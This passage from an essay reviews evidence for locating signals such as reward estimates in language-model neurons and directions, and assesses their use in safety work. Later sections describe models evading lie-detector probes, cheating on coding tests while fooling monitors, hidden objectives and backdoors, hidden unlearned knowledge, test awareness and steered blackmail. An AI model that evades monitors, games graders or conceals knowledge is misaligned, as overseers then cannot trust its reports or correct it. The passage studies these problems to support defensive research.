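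The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can estimate V(s) from scored answers, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a model values tradition. A questionnaire records what the model writes about tradition, and editing neurons that encourage words about customs and family could change its answers without affecting what it does in other situations. The values also overlap. Schwartz's theory places "enjoying life" under both self-enhancement and openness to change, so similar questions may link one neuron to both orientations.

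*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) describes individual neurons found in a search of this kind. One responds to descriptions of charity and community support, which is plausible for a neuron linked to values. Others respond to sentences that begin with "This" or "I", to lists of items, or to references to Twitter. These may help produce the format in which a model talks about values. Such examples are a good reason to check the neurons on texts with the same format but different content.

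### What changes with a direction or feature

Directions allow more precise interventions than coordinates. Return to the four-coordinate stream (3, 3, −1, 3), whose reading is 5 for "French" and 1 for "plural". Setting the first coordinate to zero changes both readings, to 3.5 and −0.5. To remove "French" as a direction, a researcher instead subtracts the reading times the direction:

(3, 3, −1, 3) − 5 × (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5)

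The reading for "French" is now 0, and the reading for "plural" is still 1 because the two directions are perpendicular. Directions for sadness and grief overlap, so removing one also removes part of the other. A reading of 0 may also be unusual for the model, as with zero ablation of a neuron.

Directions are also easier to find than neurons, because any two sets of texts have a difference in mean activations, whether or not the model uses it. Sofroniew and colleagues note that their method could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness just as well. The choice of texts therefore matters as much for finding directions as the choice of score does for selecting neurons.

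Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they learn features without labels. But researchers still have to pick a feature from thousands, and the best match will look good partly by chance. Demircan and colleagues have stronger evidence for their features than correlation alone, because removing them also affected the model's behaviour.

Researchers could test whether any of these signals lies mostly in a few coordinates by scaling its direction to length 1, so that its squared entries add up to 1, and measuring how much of that total comes from the largest 1% of them. If the value axis were spread evenly, they would account for 1% of the total. If they accounted for half, the axis would be concentrated in a few coordinates, and researchers could check whether a reward probe relies on the same ones.

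Several of these studies may also have found the same direction under different names. Steering with either the value axis or the functional welfare axis affects confidence and backtracking, and the welfare axis aligns with pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Researchers could test this by extracting the value, welfare and emotion directions from one model, removing the part they share, and steering with what is left. If the value axis still changed confidence after everything it shares with pleasant emotions was removed, it would be more likely to represent an estimate of success.

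## What a located signal shows about how a model reasons

Even if the value axis is an estimate of success, that estimate might usually have no effect on the model's output, affect only when the model checks its work, or lead the model to produce words that raise the estimate. A headline about a "reward signal" could refer to any of these possibilities, which fit into a series of five claims, each stronger than the one before.

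| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why the claim above it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the signal | Good predictions on new data, better than from the words alone or an untrained network | |
| The model uses the signal | Changing it within its normal range changes the output as expected | The rest of the network may never read the information |
| The unit serves this signal specifically | The same change has little effect on unrelated tasks, and the unit is rarely active without the signal | Many unrelated tasks may depend on the unit |
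| The unit plays a stated part in a computation | Researchers know what sets the unit and what reads it, and can predict what happens if it takes another value | A unit can matter for only one task without carrying anything about that task |
| The model pursues what the signal measures | The model picks whichever action raises the signal, even after circumstances change which action that is | A computation can use a quantity without working to increase it |

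Finding a signal in a system doesn't show whether the system acts to raise it. A laptop and a robot vacuum cleaner both measure their battery charge. When the charge is low, the laptop dims its screen and the vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock. Both use the signal, but only the vacuum cleaner acts to raise it. An engineer who had found only the charge sensor couldn't tell which device it came from.

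### Information that the model has but does not use

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that looked almost identical. Both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

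The feature whose suppression had no effect feeds later features for writing colours as numerical codes. When the prompt asked for the code for green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So an ablation that has no effect shows only that the model didn't rely on the unit for the prompt tested.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank each group by which feature would change the model's answer. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding a list of the later features each one fed into improved this to 0.381. The test was small, but it suggests that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does.

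### Needed for a task, or about the task

Neuroscientists have argued about similar problems for decades. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack criticised "reverse inference", which is reasoning from activity in a brain area to the mental process behind it. Even if language tasks reliably activate an area, activity there may not mean that the person is using language, because other tasks may activate it too. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference:

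P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

Using a database of brain-imaging experiments, Poldrack found that activity in Broca's area, which textbooks link to language, raised the probability that a task involved language from 50% to only 69%.

The same arithmetic applies to a unit in a language model. Suppose a "failure" unit is active on 90% of passages in which the model is failing and on 30% of other passages, and the model is failing 10% of the time. When the unit is active, the probability that the model is failing is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists here because they can run the model on millions of varied texts and count how often the unit is active for other reasons.

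Ablation doesn't remove the problem, as Jonas and Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the chip from an early home computer while it ran three video games, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Some transistors each stopped just one of the games from starting when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations such as adding, and one game happened to depend on a particular operation when the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

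This example casts doubt even on double dissociations. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, researchers have exactly the pattern they hope to see, yet neither transistor has anything to do with the content of a game. To find out what such a transistor does, they have to look at its inputs and the parts it sends signals to.

### Tracing a computation through its steps

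Arora and colleagues did this for two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, and their study is the best positive case for localisation in neurons. The first task was to match verbs to subjects. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". With S as the model's margin for the correct verb form, they scored each neuron by

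scoreₙ = (aₙ − a′ₙ) × ∂S/∂aₙ

where aₙ is the neuron's activation on one opening and a′ₙ is its activation on the other. A neuron that is equally active for both gets a score of zero, however important it is in general.

Ordinary gradients are noisy in a deep network, so the researchers used RelP, which computes the gradient while holding the normalisation scales, the attention weights, and the nonlinear part of each neuron's gate fixed at their values for the current input. The remaining computation is mostly addition, plus the multiplication inside each gated neuron. For the neuron with a gate input of 3 and a second input of −2, whose activation is −5.7, this gradient would, without a further correction, credit each input with the full −5.7, for a total of −11.4. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the activation. The equal split is a convention, since neither input could have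 produced the activation alone.

RelP needs one backward pass through the network, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients needed ten. Because RelP freezes parts of the computation, its scores leave out a neuron's effect on attention patterns and any effect it has by rescaling the residual stream, as entropy neurons do. But Arora and colleagues tested the chosen neurons in the original model with nothing frozen, so bad scores would have made the circuit do poorly in that test rather than falsely appear to succeed.

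Under mean ablation, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on new sentences. A neuron at two tokens counts as two. The attention layers ran normally, and the new sentences followed the same four templates as the old ones, so agreement in ordinary prose may depend on more neurons.

The important neurons also seem to have different, sensible roles at different words. At the subject, they are mostly in the middle layers, and one is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, they are mostly in the final layers and respond to contexts that call for particular verb forms.

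For the second task, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't mention Texas, so the model must either work out the state first or have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

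They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, but the effects of the other five groups matched their labels. In most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

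That error is much more informative than a fall in accuracy. Almost any damage can cause a wrong answer, but general damage would be unlikely to make the model repeatedly answer "Texas" instead of "Austin" and make the same kind of mistake for other states. The model had apparently identified the state but failed to go on to its capital. Destroying an intermediate step shows only that a later step depended on it. Researchers can learn more by changing the step, because the rest of the computation still runs and they can check whether the later steps change as they should.

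The result for the "Texas" neurons is less clear. If they only raise the score of "Austin", suppressing them would make the model give its second most likely answer, which would probably be another capital. A better test would replace their activations with those from a question about a Californian city. If the model uses these neurons to determine which state's capital to give, it should then answer "Sacramento", which a random choice among state capitals would produce only one time in fifty. The swap should also change the answers to other questions, such as who governs the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues rescaled the activations but did not swap them.

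The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand and chose how strongly to intervene on each group. Their six-step diagram covers less than a tenth of the neurons that passed their threshold, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Researchers often support a claim about location by changing the unit and showing that the model's behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

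The study used causal tracing to find where a fact was stored. This method adds noise to the vectors for the subject, which can stop the model from recalling the fact. In one example, adding noise to "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. The study then restored the original MLP activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back. To change a fact, it used ROME, which rewrites part of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

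Tracing was almost useless for predicting where an edit would work. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts elsewhere. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Much of the variation was still unexplained, so the small gain can't be explained just by nearly every edit succeeding. The researchers conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. Tracing may correctly locate information, but a successful edit is not evidence that it does.

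*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can work in the wrong place. In its example, a tiny network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third. The output always equals x. The first value never affects it, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces its reading along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the reading from a run on x = 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes its information from a value that has no effect on the output and uses it to change a value that normally carries no information, yet the network behaves as if the researcher had found where it stores x.

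Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so changes to the activations along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for a direction that encodes which of two names came first, in prompts like the one about Mary and John. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's margin for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the other name.

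| What they patched | Direction in an MLP layer | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect when the part that later layers cannot read is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly favors the correct name. The model evidently doesn't get this information from that layer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. They show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to this kind of patch, which would explain why ROME succeeds in layers that do not hold the fact.

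Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so one that removes half the margin still matters. The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may do nothing more general than produce the other fact's answer.

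The reply's main argument is that good directions also fail the test for illusions. In the tiny network, the third hidden value carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching x = 5 into x = 1 with only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test.

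This calculation doesn't scale the remainder up to length 1, the length Makelov and colleagues use when they define the patch. With that scaling, the output is 5 and the direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the network has a single output and the remainder therefore always points the same way. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a real MLP layer, which has hundreds of outputs.

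The technical dispute reflects a difference in aims. Wu and colleagues see unused pathways as real structure in the network, which is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model. But the claim that a model *uses* a signal is about its normal operation, and a pathway that only the experimenter activates is misleading evidence for that claim.

### When the label is too generous

A correctly located unit may still carry less than its name suggests. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, studied grammar in BERT with the method that Dai and colleagues had used to find "knowledge neurons". They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that were not part of the search, and made most singular words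 more likely.

Suppressing this apparent plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word is correct with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plural ones, so the neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2% of sentences. As with the neurons for facts, the method found so few neurons partly because of its adjustable threshold. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to control a related skill in a different model, so BERT's two neurons are probably a small part of a larger mechanism.

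Niu and colleagues also used ROME to edit facts in GPT-2 XL. After an edit changed the model's answer for who treats a toothache from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The failed edits support this less strongly than the grammar results do. If ROME can change an answer by editing a layer that doesn't store the fact, an edit that fails to carry over to a synonym may reflect how ROME works rather than how the model stores facts.

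### More than one explanation can fit

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or it could detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately.

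The researchers found 85 different circuits in this one network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations as logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that matched the steps. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their values with those from another input changed the output exactly as the procedure predicted. The same kind of swap would test the "Texas" neurons. Both procedures passed, in 159 different arrangements.

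The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which learn many tasks. Many of the circuits may also be minor variants of each other. The circuit search tested only whether a circuit could produce the behaviour alone. Arora and colleagues also measured whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit, which rules out cases where a second, independent circuit can take over.

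This lack of uniqueness is harmless for some purposes. If two explanations predict the same behaviour and the same response to every intervention, an engineer can use either. The lack of uniqueness matters more for claims about what a model is "really" doing, such as whether it uses an estimate of its own success.

### Expected success and the pursuit of reward

Researchers have shown that a probe can decode expected success. Xu and colleagues' probes predict correct answers better than chance, even on problems from a different dataset, although clues such as question length may account for part of this. There is also fair evidence that models use a signal like this. When Jiang and colleagues steered with the value axis, the model's stated confidence and its backtracking changed in the expected directions. Zeroing Xu and colleagues' coordinates adds little to this evidence, because it also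 removes everything else the coordinates encode.

The evidence does not establish that these signals are specific to what they are said to represent. The value axis also responds to harmless changes in how a program looks, the similar axis found by Han and colleagues overlaps with pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and only one dissociation supports the specificity of Xu and colleagues' coordinates. None of these groups traced what computes the estimate or which components use it, so the signals' role in the model's computation remains unspecified.

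An experiment modelled on the Dallas question could supply some of this. Researchers could record the value reading while a model works on a problem it finds easy, then insert it at the same stage of a problem it finds hard. If the reading is an estimate of success, the model should check its work less, state a higher probability of success, and attempt the problem more often when it has the option to skip it. A direction that only promotes confident wording would change the stated probability but should not affect which problems the model attempts.

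Training a model on rewards doesn't establish that it seeks reward, because training strengthens whatever computation led to high scores, and that computation may not involve predicting the score. The models that Han and colleagues trained to reach "Gold" in a maze might be pursuing reward, or they might have learned a habit of moving towards one emoji.

Psychologists distinguish habit from pursuit of a goal in animals by making the outcome less valuable. A rat that presses a lever for food out of habit keeps pressing after the food is made unappealing, while a rat pursuing the food stops. The equivalent in the maze would be telling the model that Gold now subtracts points. If the model avoided Gold at once, that would be evidence against a simple habit, but the model might only be following the new instructions.

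To tell whether a model is pursuing reward or trying to solve the task, researchers need a case where the two conflict. Suppose a model learns that a faulty grader accepts any answer ending in 7. If the correct answer ends in another digit, a model trying to solve the problem will still give it, while one pursuing reward will find a reason to give an answer ending in 7. To connect this behaviour to a located signal, researchers would also have to show that the signal is higher for the answer ending in 7 before the model chooses it, and that lowering the signal for that answer changes the choice.

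No result so far comes close to showing this for reward. Sofroniew and colleagues changed which activities Claude preferred by adding emotion vectors to the descriptions. This shows that a model's internal assessment of an option can affect its choice, but the assessment was of how pleasant the activity seemed. Goel and colleagues found a "desperation" feature that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when they added it to the activations. Without steering, the model generally recognised the test and refused, so the experiment shows that the feature can cause blackmail but doesn't establish what the model was trying to achieve.

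## Whether localisation helps or harms safety work

A safety team can use a neuron without knowing everything it does. If a neuron is active on most requests for help with a cyberattack and on little else, a developer can use it to flag such requests, regardless of how it affects the model's answer. Mistakes about the neuron's role do more harm when the developer treats low activation as evidence that a model is harmless, or trains the model to keep the activation low.

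### Neurons as detectors and controls

A model's own neurons are available without labelled examples or extra training, so Shone and Dunlap tested how well these neurons work as safety tools in open-weight models. They chose neurons for a concept using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that most activated each neuron, its automated description, and the words its output vector promotes.

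The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron may respond to a topic even when a request avoids the obvious words, but a trained classifier can combine many units and learn from examples which text counts as harmful. Neurons are therefore most useful for detecting a new kind of misuse, before anyone has collected examples.

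Sparse autoencoder features have had mixed results as inputs to safety classifiers. When Anthropic built classifiers for text about biological weapons, features had advantages in a few situations, but raw activations were a strong baseline and simpler to use. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on features beat probes on raw activations when the monitor had to run on little computing power. When more computing power was available, prompting the model was a reasonable baseline, though probes could do much better with enough training data.

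Activation probes are already in commercial use. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that use a probe as the first check for jailbreaks, at a small fraction of the cost of a language-model classifier. These probes can work whether or not the signs of a jailbreak are concentrated in a few neurons.

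Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparisons like this depend on how researchers measure side effects. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, since a model may still choose the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

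### Finding hidden behaviours

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, and so has no labelled examples to train a classifier on. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons help in this situation. According to 新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they collected 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Ten were clean controls. The other 58 added a hidden behaviour, such as believing false facts or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Some models hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied it when a user guessed correctly.

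Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 58 altered models without being told what any of them had learned. It audited each model three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| Auditor's tools | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the direction that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

With neuron readings, the auditor was right in about 24 more of the 174 audits than with the first two tools alone. One adapter made a model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

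This was possible because Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which lets them notice a change even if nothing triggers the behaviour. Fine-tuning also seems to reuse neurons for the roles they learned earlier, so existing descriptions still help. But the method needs a clean original, and a developer looking for a motive that arose during the original model's own training may not have one. The researchers also knew what every adapter did, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the findings against descriptions of the training that real auditors would not have.

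*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit that tested human teams. The researchers taught a model about errors supposedly made by reward models, which are networks that score answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others that training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

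Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. The test with 68 adapters is more informative about this because it added one tool at a time. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the hidden-objective model, so other groups can try different tools on the same model.

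Auditors can read a model's internals without localisation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. On a benchmark with an intentionally misaligned model, auditing agents that could read these descriptions did better than baseline agents, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

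### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Developers can train a model to forget dangerous information, a procedure called unlearning. They usually check the result with a test such as WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some unlearned models score close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that models gave to the wording of each answer, without asking for a letter. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained. But some correct answers may be easier to spot from their wording, so a similar model that had never seen the information would be a useful control.

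Changing the models' internals provides more direct evidence. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place. This result alone is ambiguous, because a reset could also restore information that unlearning had actually removed. But a few dozen neurons probably cannot hold many facts. In their companion work on facts, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 facts.

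In another experiment, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. The researchers removed this shift from models trained with two of the methods, without putting anything back. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The knowledge must have survived in those models, since removing a shift could hardly have supplied the answers.

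The methods hid knowledge in different ways. Some worked like a backdoor that disrupted the model's computation when it read cybersecurity text. Others seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppressed it near the output. A multiple-choice score cannot distinguish either kind of hiding from real forgetting.

Deeb and Roger found similar evidence in 2024 without examining neurons, as 新智元 notes. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. Examining neurons was therefore not needed to discover the problem, but it helped to explain how the unlearning methods had failed.

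### When a quiet neuron looks like an absent motive

A neuron labelled "deception" may be inactive because the model has no intention to deceive, because the test did not include the situation that triggers deception, or because the model represents this kind of deception elsewhere. Treating these cases alike gives developers false assurance.

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* tested probes on models that had been trained to turn harmful when they encountered a trigger. Researchers built the probes from the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to generic questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The probes predicted harmful behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, without using any information about the trigger. But training a model to switch between two kinds of behaviour may create an unusually clear internal difference, so probes may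 not work as well on a motive that develops gradually in ordinary training.

Harabor and colleagues built a direction from six of the same questions and tried to turn off the backdoors in 16 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. The direction might still be a good detector, but a developer could not assume that suppressing it had removed the behaviour.

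A short calculation shows how much a quiet reading is worth. Suppose that 5% of models have a dangerous motive, that a monitor detects 90% of such motives, and that it raises a false alarm for 2% of harmless models. When the monitor is quiet, the probability that a motive is present is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.5%

Now suppose that the 90% detection rate applies only to motives like those used to build the monitor, that these make up half of all dangerous motives, and that the monitor misses the rest. It then detects 45% of dangerous motives, and if it raises no alarm, the probability that the model has one is 2.9%. The monitor still lowers the risk from 5%, but the remaining risk is more than five times as high as the developer thinks.

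The same objection applies to every other safety test, and checking a model's outputs may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring a model's internals could catch some of what people miss when they read its text.

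How much a neuron-based check adds to another test depends on whether the two fail in the same cases. If each misses 10% of dangerous behaviour, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same cases. Anthropic says it combines classifiers with other safeguards partly in the hope that their failures will be less correlated. False assurance is most harmful when a developer skips another test because a neuron shows little activity.

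### Models that know they are being tested

A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only because of the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that descriptions of activations suggested this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more often than the models mentioned it. These descriptions need checking, because the network that writes them can produce plausible but false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods, including changes to the prompts.

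A more speculative proposal is to look for test awareness in a model's internal estimate of reward. If a model predicts that it will be graded differently in a test, the estimate might jump when it detects a clue that it is being tested. This hypothesis is untested. The experiments by Xu and colleagues concern whether an answer will be correct, and their probe's prediction could also rise because a test question is short, familiar or easy.

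Researchers could test whether the method detects test awareness by using pairs of prompts that set the same task at the same difficulty but differ in whether the setting looks artificial. The reading should change when a prompt contains clues that it is a test, and stay the same when the wording changes just as much without adding such clues. It should also predict whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it. Even then, the method would need to detect test awareness better than a probe trained directly for that purpose.

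### Training on an internal signal

Once researchers have found a signal for honesty, they may want to reward the model for it. The risk is that training breaks the link between the signal and honesty. A simple reward would be

R = task reward − α × p

where p is a probe's estimate that the answer is dishonest and α sets the size of the penalty. The model can raise R by being honest, by lying in ways that the probe misses, or by changing how it represents lies internally.

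Suppose training gives a reward of 0.5 for an honest answer, 1 for a lie that the probe misses and −1 for a lie that it catches. If the probe catches 80% of lies, the average reward for lying is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so honesty is better. But if the model finds a kind of lie that the probe catches only 10% of the time, the average reward for that kind is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training will then favour that kind of lie, even though the probe looked accurate on the original mixture of lies.

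Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. They used the detector when labelling which answers training should prefer. With a reinforcement-learning method that let the model try new answers, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. A method that learned from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. Such a method gives the model less opportunity to discover lies that the detector misses.

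The training algorithm also affects what kind of evasion to expect. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the update for an answer is proportional to

R × ∇ log P(answer)

Here ∇ log P(answer) is the change in the weights that makes the answer more likely. The probe's estimate affects only the number R, so the algorithm reinforces answers that received low estimates but doesn't calculate how to alter the activations the probe reads. A method that calculates gradients through the probe would push those activations directly towards values that the probe classifies as honest.

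Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using coding tasks in which models could cheat by writing the expected test results into a program. The models' internal representations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without a probe penalty, and this drift could make the probe fail. The penalty itself instead encouraged models to cheat and add a justification that lowered the probe's estimate. When the penalty and the pressure to stay close to the original model were both strong enough, training produced honest models.

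One way to avoid the drift is to have a frozen copy of the original model read the new model's answers, and to run the probe on that copy. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al., 2026) did this, using hallucination probes as a source of reward. The full procedure made Gemma 3 12B 58% less likely to hallucinate while preserving its scores on standard benchmarks. Training the new model doesn't change how the frozen copy represents text, but the new model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe, so researchers need to check factual accuracy separately.

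These experiments show why developers need to validate an internal signal again after training a model on it, but they don't support a ban on such training. The danger is smaller when researchers use a signal only to choose among reasoning steps from a fixed model, as in Xu and colleagues' guided search, because the selection cannot change how the model encodes the signal. A developer who trains on one probe can keep another out of training as a check, though the second may also fail if it relies on the same information.

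### Removing safeguards

Knowing where a safeguard is in a model can also help someone remove it. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 public models whose names indicate that they no longer refuse requests as the original models did.

The same kind of knowledge can help developers build protection that is harder to undo. Researchers at Anthropic have worked on confining dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters, so that developers can delete it after training. If the deletion works, the released model has no hidden knowledge to recover. Developers would have to test this by trying to recover the knowledge, because the unlearning results show that a low score on questions does not prove it is gone.

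### Detailed understanding or simpler tools

Research on neurons also takes time that safety researchers could spend on other methods. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has become less hopeful. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda saw no way to understand AI systems' thoughts deeply and reliably, and considered the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead".

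In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on related tasks that researchers can test today. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing complex methods only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

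Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that it now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include harmful incidents that developers need to investigate and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. The team still studies the basic science of how models think and generalise, so the change is partly in the level of detail it seeks. Finding out what a model was considering when it broke a rule may not require an account of every neuron involved.

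Critics think this approach could discourage the research that matters most in the long run. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging projects by performance on set tasks selects for whatever beats the baselines, even if it produces no understanding. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the practical benefits of major breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict. Newton could hardly have forecast how mechanics would change the world. This is a good argument for funding some research without an immediate use, but it doesn't show that studying neurons will lead to a breakthrough.

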